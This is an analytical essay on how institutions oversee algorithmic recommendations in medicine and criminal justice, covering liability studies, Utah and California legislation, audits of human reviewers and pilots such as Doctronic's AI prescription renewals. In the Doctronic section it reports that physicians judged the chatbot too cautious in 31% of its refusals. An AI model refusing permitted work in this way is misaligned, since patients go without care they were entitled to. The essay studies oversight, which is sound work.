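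The figures near the line are rough, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The study also recorded judges' decisions but not their motives, so some judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. But the result is hard to explain by information alone, and Albright cites similar evidence from Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that when officials miscalculated a sentencing guideline, the wrong number changed the sentence.

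Besides forecasting risk and advising what to do, a recommendation determines who looks responsible if things go wrong. Lenient advice can therefore make a reviewer more willing to be lenient. Kentucky's judges had been releasing about a third of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and the legislature gave them political cover to release more. Harsh advice discourages leniency for the same reason. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. A school therapist quoted by Albright imagined being asked "you're just going to let them go?" after overruling a high-risk warning.

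Elections temporarily increase this pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before an election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Judges' ability to identify dangerous defendants doesn't improve for those few weeks, so the change is more likely to reflect fear of a damaging headline. Some of it may be general harshness rather than deference to the tool. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more closely did little for public safety.

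### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's reversed version the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

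Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). The researchers explained that people assume the human operator controls how the technology is used. But if a radiologist misses a bleed on a head scan, hers may be the only name on the report even though the vendor trained the model, the hospital chose the alert threshold, and a manager decided how many scans she would read that night.

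Sometimes the operator does have control, and then it is fair to blame her. A radiologist with ten minutes, a clear image and full authority who ignores an obvious bleed has made her own mistake. Conversely, the article that Legal Theory Blog summarises argues that an operator's lack of control doesn't automatically make the hospital or the developer liable. A court still has to establish who controlled the conditions that mattered and that poor oversight caused the injury.

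### What mock jurors punish

Two experiments tested how people judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. The first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, asked participants who had read a malpractice case whether the radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people took part and that each read one of five versions. In one case, read by 652 adults, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. The table combines figures from Nonalgorithmic and Brown University.

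| What jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | about 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

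If the five groups were about equal in size, each had around 130 people, so the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the jump to 72.9% is too large to be. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, the figure was similar, at 78.7%, when the AI had found the cancer.

Part of this penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who was warned about a particular scan had more reason to look again than one who wasn't. But jurors saw only a case in which the AI was right. There may be just as many cases in which the radiologist correctly dismissed a false alarm, but patients don't sue over those. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the penalty disappeared.

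Even when jurors are told the AI's error rates, disagreeing with it is still legally riskier for a radiologist than agreeing. Without the error rates, 73% of jurors sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed the AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. With them, the shares fell to 49% and 33%. The gap narrowed only from about 23 points to about 16, because jurors also became more lenient toward the radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI. A doctor thinking only about lawsuits would be wise to order another scan whenever the AI flags something.

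Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. It would also distort the statistics on oversight, because a hospital whose radiologists accepted nearly every flag to protect themselves might conclude that they trusted the tool.

The second experiment varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 people read about another brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again with it. Her conclusion was wrong in both versions, but 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 52.9%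 when she had read it twice.

That brings the figure close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, though the two studies used different participants. This gives hospitals a reason to have radiologists judge before seeing the AI's finding, even where doing so doesn't improve accuracy. The experiment didn't test the second reading separately from forming a view beforehand, so it can't show which of them impressed jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that it's unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality. A second reading also takes time that radiologists may not have.

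Real trials differ from both experiments because jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before deciding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court. But doctors respond to the risk they perceive. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes radiologists' fear of disagreeing with AI and being wrong: "this will be used against you."

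### Utah's draft on who pays

The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's framework for dividing responsibility also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These contract terms settle who pays if a product leads to a lawsuit, and a hospital that accepts a bad one may have to pay for the vendor's mistake.

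Utah's draft law of November 2026, which also defines meaningful review, goes some way towards a shield. Nonalgorithmic describes its main liability clauses:

- A clinician doesn't fall below the standard of care merely by using AI or by choosing not to.
- When a clinician follows a wrong output, courts must presume that her care was adequate, unless something the system displayed could reasonably have alerted her to the mistake. The patient can defeat this by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught it.
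- The presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer, who remain answerable for choosing, configuring, deploying and monitoring the system.
- If a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it counts as a health care provider and can face a malpractice claim. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. The patient can recover the full amount from any one of them.
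- A sandbox agreement with the state can't waive malpractice liability.

The draft would weaken the crumple zone, because a hospital couldn't shift blame onto a clinician who had no way of seeing the error. The presumption covers clinicians who follow a wrong output, but Nonalgorithmic describes no matching presumption for those who reject a correct one, the group mock jurors punished most. A doctor who is unsure could reasonably conclude that following the AI is legally safer.

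The condition about what the system showed could also give clinicians better legal protection when their screens are less informative. If a tool displays a confidence of only 25%, a patient's lawyer can argue that the clinician could have seen the warning. Juries would have to decide, case by case, what a reasonable provider would have noticed.

### California's vetoed protection for overrides

California's AB 2575 dealt with disagreement more directly. Its author, Assembly Member Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI and that the workers then risk blame when the advice fails. The alleged targets at UnitedHealth are an example of such pressure. It is unclear how common this pressure is, because most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and from unions with an interest in the outcome.

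California's AB 2575, as described in an April analysis, would have required hospitals and clinics to notify staff in writing that they may override a tool when their professional judgment requires it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). By June, legislators had cut back the bill's disclosure duties. That version would have required health facilities to give staff, on request, a list of their clinical tools and a summary of how each one worked and how it performed (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 2575*, 2026).

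The second part barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her override of a tool or her reliance on it. She could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The word "solely" left a loophole, because a hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for her overrides could claim it was also punishing her for working too slowly.

The third part concerned lawsuits. In negligence law, a superseding cause is a later event that ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. A developer might argue that a nurse's failure to override its tool was such an event. California already stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. AB 2575 would also have stopped them from using the nurse's failure as a complete defence, though they could still have argued that she was partly at fault to reduce their own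 share of the responsibility.

Nurses were the bill's main supporters. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the president of the California Nurses Association said that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients, and that employers wanted them to keep quiet about being overruled by machines. Opponents included the California Hospital Association, the Chamber of Commerce and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. Doctors' offices would also have had to comply with the bill.

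Opponents argued that the bill was far too broad. It would have covered long-established tools such as medication alerts and clinical scores, and they said the paperwork would take time from patients and discourage clinics in poorer areas from using helpful software. Technology groups added that note-taking and scheduling programs might fall under it. They also objected to a ban on replacing professional judgment, because AI that screens images for tumours already does part of a radiologist's work. These complaints had some merit in April, but amendments then removed that ban, exempted administrative software and limited the disclosures, so the objection to breadth was weaker by the time the bill passed.

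Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, the deadline for his decision, but he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the vetoed bill would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. His veto message didn't discuss the clause on lawsuits.

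The objection has merit. If a hospital dismisses a nurse who overrode a sepsis alert, it will probably say that she gave poor care, and an employment official is badly placed to judge whether she did. But a future bill could still protect her by having a medical or nursing board judge her care and leaving the commissioner to decide whether the employer retaliated.

### Losing the information needed to object

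It's hard to contradict a tool without knowing how often it is wrong. From 28 December 2026, a US federal rule known as HTI-5 will make this harder by ending required disclosures about predictive tools in health record systems. Many clinicians encounter such tools in these systems, including sepsis scores like Epic's.

The old disclosures did not guarantee good information. A vendor can publish a flattering figure, and Epic reported better accuracy for its sepsis model than Michigan's researchers found. A hospital learns more by testing a tool on its own patients than by reading the vendor's summary. But a summary gives staff something to check, and a small hospital without data scientists may have no other information. Hospitals can still demand the information in a contract, but a large hospital group will find that easier than a rural clinic will.

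Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain the information before they switch on a tool, which would partly replace the federal requirement within the state. AB 2575 would have given California's clinicians a right to ask their employer for the information.

The loss could also affect lawsuits. Mock jurors were much more lenient toward a radiologist once they knew how often the AI raised false alarms, but her lawyer can present that figure only if someone has measured it. HTI-5 concerns tools in health record systems, so it needn't affect scan readers sold separately. But without that figure, a doctor sued for overriding a sepsis score might lose her best defence.

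### Powers an institution can grant

A hospital or court doesn't have to wait for legislation to make disagreement safer. It could give its reviewers the following:

- **Equal effort.** A reviewer gives a one-line reason whether she agrees or disagrees, so that neither choice is quicker.
- **A way to buy time.** She can pass a doubtful case to a colleague or hold it back, and the delay doesn't count against her productivity.
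- **A first opinion on record.** The software stores her own reading, with the time, before it shows the AI's answer.
- **Local error rates.** The hospital measures how often the tool's flags and all-clears are wrong, shows staff the figures and keeps them for use in court.
- **No targets for agreement.** Managers may not use her override rate in decisions about pay, promotion or discipline. If they think she gives poor care, other clinicians review the cases.
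- **Legal backing.** The hospital promises in writing to defend her if she followed its procedure, whether she accepted the output or rejected it.
- **A way to stop the tool.** She can report a suspected fault to someone who has the authority to switch the system off the same day.

Only the first opinion and the error rates have experimental support, all of it from studies with mock jurors. The other measures are inferred from the reasons people comply, so an institution that adopts them should treat them as a trial.

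Courts have fewer options, because no court administrator can protect a judge from voters. But a court can decide whether to show judges a recommendation or only a forecast. In Kentucky, the recommendation alone changed decisions, so a court that wants judges to think independently has a reason to show only the forecast. A court could also announce in advance that it expects judges to disagree with the tool in some share of cases, as Wisconsin's corrections department did when it told the *Loomis* court to expect this in about 10% of cases. A judge criticised for an override could then point to the policy. The court shouldn't turn that share into a quota, which would be as arbitrary as requiring judges to agree with the tool a set percentage of the time.

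Making overrides easier also makes it easier to act on prejudice. Albright cites research suggesting that decision-makers respond to algorithms differently depending on a person's age or social class, and New York City's judges granted the recommended release to white defendants far more often than to Black defendants. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people in each of two groups, and judges override it for 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second. If a simpler procedure doubles the overrides in both groups, the gap in releases grows from 10 people (90 versus 80) to 20 (80 versus 60), even though the judges are no more prejudiced than before.

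Overrides can also reduce disparities, as they did at Allegheny County's child abuse hotline, so institutions shouldn't make them difficult again. An institution can protect staff who override a tool and still let colleagues reverse their decisions. A nurse should be able to reject a sepsis alert without fearing for her job, while a second clinician remains free to examine the patient and overrule her.

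## How can an institution tell whether its oversight works?

A hospital can train its radiologists and protect them from blame and still not know whether they catch the AI's mistakes. Green argues that governments have mostly not tried to find out whether human oversight works. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. In 2022, he found no policy that required an agency to test how well people and an algorithm work together before adopting the algorithm.

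### Green's case against unproven oversight

Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and get little help from explanations. A policy that assumes otherwise makes a flawed tool look safe. It also lets an agency promote a tool's strengths, then play down its role when criticized. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a second opinion that staff must review.

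When something goes wrong, the staff take the blame. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. Green thinks if officials won't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

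His claim about people's abilities does not hold in every setting. The hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores, and clinicians reading knee scans did better than their AI tool alone. But these results support his remedy, because nobody could have predicted them from the wording of a policy.

Under Green's proposal, an agency must first justify using the algorithm by showing that the use doesn't violate basic rights, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. It must then show that people can oversee the tool, and everyone should presume that the oversight doesn't work until the agency produces evidence. Green suggests quick laboratory tests with lay people to find problems and try out fixes, followed by tests with the professionals who will oversee the tool. The agency must also plan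 how to monitor overrides after adoption, for instance for racial disparities. The public or an elected body must approve the agency's report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

Proving that oversight works takes money and time, and people go on making mistakes in the meantime. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that good experiments need specialists and that their results may not carry over to another setting. In the knee study, the tool raised clinicians' accuracy by about nine percentage points. If a hospital with similar staff spent a year gathering its own proof before using the tool, it would go without that gain in the meantime.

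Green partly answers this by pointing out that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its practice in other ways. He also judges a tool by whether it improves human decisions, a standard that is easier to meet where existing practice is worse. An institution could reduce the remaining harm from delay by introducing the tool in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its risk scores, and learning from the comparison. This exposes some people to an unproven arrangement, so it makes most sense after successful laboratory tests.

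In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) wanted the EU to require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use, and to limit or prohibit oversight that fails. The simplest test he describes compares the outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed if nobody had intervened. His proposal is close to Green's, although he describes Green as wanting to abandon human oversight. Green rejects simply removing it.

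### What an auditor can learn from documents

A checklist is the easiest test to run. *How to Test for Compliance* gives sample items based on Article 14, such as whether the reviewer has been trained on the system's limits and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has an assessor confirm that an operator can take control at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) adds questions about who is responsible for oversight and at which stages it happens.

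Such a list can't show whether reviewers catch errors. An auditor could also keep adding to it indefinitely, with questions about shift lengths, eyesight or the reviewer's knowledge of statistics. Where the standards are vague, an institution can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one available.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more detailed template, in which an institution describes the task, the AI, the people and the organisation, then who monitors them, what information those people get, how they decide and what they can do. It does this for people who check single outputs, those who watch the system's overall performance and those who enforce the rules. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the oversight role in a way that could let each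 leave the work to the other. An ordinary checklist might have missed this problem and recorded only that there were two trained overseers. But a completed template only describes how oversight should work, and the researchers list evaluating its effectiveness as an open problem.

### Why the override rate misleads

Most institutions' logs already contain some evidence of what reviewers do. In its audit guidance *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to record each override and the reason for it. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

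Suppose three reviewers each check 10,000 yes/no outputs and each override 5% of them.

| Tool and reviewer | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errs in 5% of cases; reviewer catches every error | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool errs in 5% of cases; reviewer overrides at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Tool errs in 20% of cases; reviewer catches a quarter of the errors | 2,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |

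The same 5% override rate can come from a good tool with a perfect reviewer, or from a poor tool with a reviewer who misses most of its errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the review of AI-written software, recommends comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate. That comparison would expose the third reviewer but not the second, whose override rate equals the tool's error rate even though she nearly doubles the number of mistakes.

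The paper also argues that someone who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs isn't reviewing, but this holds only over enough cases. If a tool errs once in 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer will most likely find nothing to override in 200 of them. The regulator's earlier advice was more careful. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the warning sign is a reviewer who routinely agrees with the outputs and also can't show that she has really assessed them.

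Logs can show when reviews were too short to be real, such as the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial, but finding subtler failures requires someone to read cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates, review times and reasons for rejection with close reading of individual decisions, because a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good.

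### An audit with 400 known answers

To measure a reviewer's skill, an auditor needs AI outputs already known to be right or wrong. Suppose a hospital takes 400 old head scans with established diagnoses. It shows its radiologists a wrong AI output on 200 of them (the seeded errors) and a correct output on the other 200. The radiologists catch 120 of the errors, or 60% (d = 0.6), and wrongly overturn 10 of the correct outputs, or 5% (f = 0.05).

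The implications depend on how often the tool errs in real use. The ranges in the last column account for random variation in a sample of this size.

| Tool's real error rate | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy before and after review | Plausible range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 90.0% → 91.5% | −1.3 to +4.3 points |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 98.0% → 94.3% | −6.7 to −0.7 points |

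Review almost certainly lowers accuracy with the better tool. It probably raises accuracy with the worse one, but 400 scans aren't enough to be sure. The uncertainty comes mostly from the 10 spoiled outputs, because when nine outputs in ten are correct, an error of one percentage point in f changes the result nine times as much as the same error in d. The hospital would therefore gain little by seeding more errors. If the rates stayed the same, it would need more than 800 correct outputs to show that review helps.

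On these figures, review breaks even when the tool errs in 7.7% of cases. The audit can't show whether the tool errs more or less often than that, because the auditor chose the mix of right and wrong outputs. To find the real error rate, the hospital has to independently check a random sample of the tool's ordinary outputs.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between oversight that detects errors and oversight that achieves synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. These radiologists detect most errors whichever tool they use, but with the 2% tool they fall short of synergy. A hospital that reported only its 60% catch rate would therefore make its oversight look more effective than it is. The hospital should also count missed bleeds and false alarms separately, because they do different amounts of harm.

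Errors this common may also make the radiologists more watchful than they are at work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested for a similar effect in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial drafts for a planted wrong figure. The reviewer checked more when the researchers told it errors were more common. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may behave differently, but if their catch rate also depends on effort, a test in which half the cases contain errors will overstate how many they catch when a tool errs in 2% of cases.

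The remedy is to make errors as rare in the audit as they are at work, which takes many cases. If 2% of cases contain errors, an audit with 200 seeded errors needs 10,000 cases. Ten radiologists could review 1,000 each, but each would see only about 20 errors, too few to assess any one radiologist reliably.

### What an experiment adds

An audit measures how well the current arrangement performs. To learn whether another would work better, the institution has to compare the two, ideally by assigning reviewers or cases at random. *How to Test for Compliance* suggests, for example, comparing several ways of explaining the AI's output and measuring which best helps people find its errors. A hospital could also compare two workloads to learn how many more errors radiologists miss when they read more scans. They might, for instance, catch 75% of errors at 40 scans a shift but only 60% at 60.

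In an experiment by Biermann and colleagues, described by Walter, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. An institution that only asked people whether they understood the algorithm would have judged the explanation a success, even though it had not led to better decisions.

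Last year's catch rate may no longer apply after a software update or a change of staff, and no law or standard settles how often to repeat the experiment. Experiments can also be too artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight uses contrived checking tasks and proxy measures. An experiment also needs an agreed right answer. A hospital can use the final diagnosis, but to test whether its judges correct unfair scores, a court must first choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* raises the same difficulty about safety, since no fact settles what is "safe enough". Somebody with authority has to choose the standard before the test, because otherwise the institution could wait for the results and choose a standard it passed.

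### Seeding errors without hurting anyone

The most realistic audit would plant errors in live work. One of the options the ICO lists is a version of this it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

In a hospital, testing oversight with planted errors can endanger patients. Radiologists who catch 60% of 200 planted errors miss 80. If half of the missed errors hid a bleed, 40 patients with a bleed would get an all-clear. A supervisor could hold each planted case and correct it before anyone acted on it, but the delay could do harm in an emergency, and one mistake in this procedure could kill someone.

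Live seeding is even harder to defend in a bail court. A false score would deceive the judge, the defendant and both lawyers in a real case, and the judge's order takes effect at once. An exam board has more time, because weeks pass between marking and results. It could plant wrong marks, see whether examiners change them, and restore the right marks before release, provided it keeps a reliable list of the marks it planted.

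Simulation avoids these risks. Reviewers work through a separate queue of cases, which can include rare and dangerous failures they might not see in years of ordinary work. But they may be less careful than usual because they know nothing is at stake, or more careful because someone is watching.

An institution can test its reviewers on closed cases, which have the complications of real records. The cases should be old enough for the reviewers to have forgotten them. A court can use only defendants whom judges released, because no one knows what the others would have done. Reviewers also can't examine the patient or question a witness. Allegheny County's hotline workers could check a wrong score against what the caller had told them, so a test that gave them only the file might have underrated them.

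An institution can also record each reviewer's first judgment during live work, before the reviewer sees the AI's answer, without deceiving anyone. For each scan, a hospital would keep the radiologist's first reading, the AI's output, her final report and, later, the confirmed diagnosis. These records let the hospital distinguish two kinds of failure that look identical in an override log. If the radiologist never saw a bleed that the AI also missed, she may need more time or a better display. If she recorded the bleed but then signed the AI's all-clear, she had the skill to find it but deferred to the AI, so the hospital should look at her confidence in the tool and the pressure on her to agree.

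In this log, a bleed that the radiologist and the AI both missed counts as a success, because usually nobody looks again at a scan they both called clear. The hospital can estimate how many bleeds were missed this way by sending a random sample of those scans to a second radiologist who sees neither opinion. If she finds 5 missed bleeds in 500 scans, then 9,000 such scans would contain about 90, though with so few found the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 210.

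## When would decisions go better without a human checking each one?

If an audit shows that radiologists reviewing a tool's outputs introduce more errors than they correct, the hospital can keep the reviews anyway, let the tool work alone on some scans, or stop using the tool. Doctors' groups mostly want a licensed person involved in every decision. Some developers and officials want proven systems to act alone on narrow tasks while people check a sample. Some civil rights groups want courts to give up risk assessment tools, even if a judge reviews them. The medical systems discussed here are neural networks and chatbots, while the justice tools are mostly points tables.

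### When people and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

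The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one task, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached only 69%. Across the experiments, the combination gained about half a standard deviation when people were better and lost about as much when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

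The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all of them used models much weaker than today's. The somewhat more recent 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. If the pattern holds, human reviewers will lower accuracy on more tasks as models improve. But in most of the experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. The losses are therefore evidence against that arrangement, and people and AI might do better if they divided the work differently.

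### Sweden's trial of one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial tested such a division in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored the scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the more suspicious scans, the regions the AI had marked.

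| | AI sets the number of readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening and before the next one is due, so they are the best available count of what screening missed. In the trial's results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the control group, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The top of that range was just under the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the new procedure passed. It also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%.

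Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have harmed the woman, but these percentages still count them as successes, so interval cancers are a more reliable measure.

MASAI is strong evidence that an AI can decide which scans are worth a second reading. It doesn't show that the AI could clear a scan by itself, because a radiologist still read every one. In the Nottingham experiment the tool was wrong in nearly half the cases, but in MASAI, which took place in ordinary screening, the AI's help in finding cancers more than made up for any it led radiologists to miss.

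### Where no reviewer is available

Letting a system act alone is easiest to justify when the alternative is no decision at all. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and determines whether an ordinary clinic should refer the patient, without an eye specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught 87% of those with more than mild damage and cleared 91% of those without it, both above targets set in advance.

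A later trial, called ACCESS, offered the AI examination to young people with diabetes during a routine visit. All of them completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an eye examination. If 100 patients have the disease, a specialist who never makes a mistake but sees only 22 of them finds 22 cases, while a system that detects 87% of cases and examines all 100 finds 87. The 22% and 87% figures come from different trials with different patients, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that even a much less accurate examination could find more cases if many more patients completed it.

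The company Doctronic makes a similar argument about repeat prescriptions in Utah. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company says that all but five of the state's counties have areas that are short of primary care physicians, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, it is fair to compare an AI with a busy doctor clearing a list of requests, since few of these patients get a careful consultation now.

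### Doctronic's renewals, step by step

Doctronic's chatbot can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient first proves her identity. The chatbot confirms her prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy, or passes her to one of the company's doctors if something looks wrong.

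The pilot went live in January 2026 with three planned phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. The renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Clinicians check a random sample.

That is the plan in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two. If so, a renewal could harm a patient without anyone having reviewed it. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it now needs 250 in each group of drugs, as well as the office's approval.

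Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months, all from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information on the other 9%, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined 28% of requests, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those.

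Of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. The AI would turn away about 87 patients whom a physician might have helped immediately.

The 97% score is biased upward because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. Her opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Both physicians also relied on the information the chatbot had collected, so if it failed to ask about dizzy spells, neither would know that the patient had them.

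Other evidence is reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. It has since started an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board.

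### Agreement is a poor test of readiness

Whether Utah's pilots advance depends largely on how often physicians agree with the AI. Legion Health, which runs another renewal pilot, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

But according to the slides, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That could mean two physicians agree on 91% of cases. If so, and if each decision is yes or no and their mistakes are unrelated, each physician is right about 95% of the time. Even a perfect system would then agree with each physician on only about 95% of cases, and it would fail a 98% test unless the reviewers deferred to it. Legion's cases may be easier to agree on, but a very high threshold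 could still reward a company whose physicians approve whatever they see.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a better measure in its *Regulatory Relief Process*. It expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of how often reviewers disagree with each other. It would be better still if some physicians judged the request before seeing the AI's answer.

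The numbers of cases are also small. If no serious error appears in *n* cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. So 250 renewals without a serious error can't rule out a rate of 12 in every 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no serious error.

### The licensing board's objection and the state's answer

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who keeps renewing without that judgment may stay on an unsuitable drug for years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

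The state refused the next day. It replied that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was approving every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to examine the data, and the two later formed a joint working group.

The reply answers the worry about phase one. The board's medical argument is strongest for the phases in which no physician reviews the request first, and a safe phase one would be little evidence that those are safe. But the board compared the AI with an ideal renewal, and nobody has shown that Utah's physicians ordinarily provide one. A useful test would send a random set of requests through ordinary practices and compare how often they and the AI miss a drug interaction or an overdue blood test.

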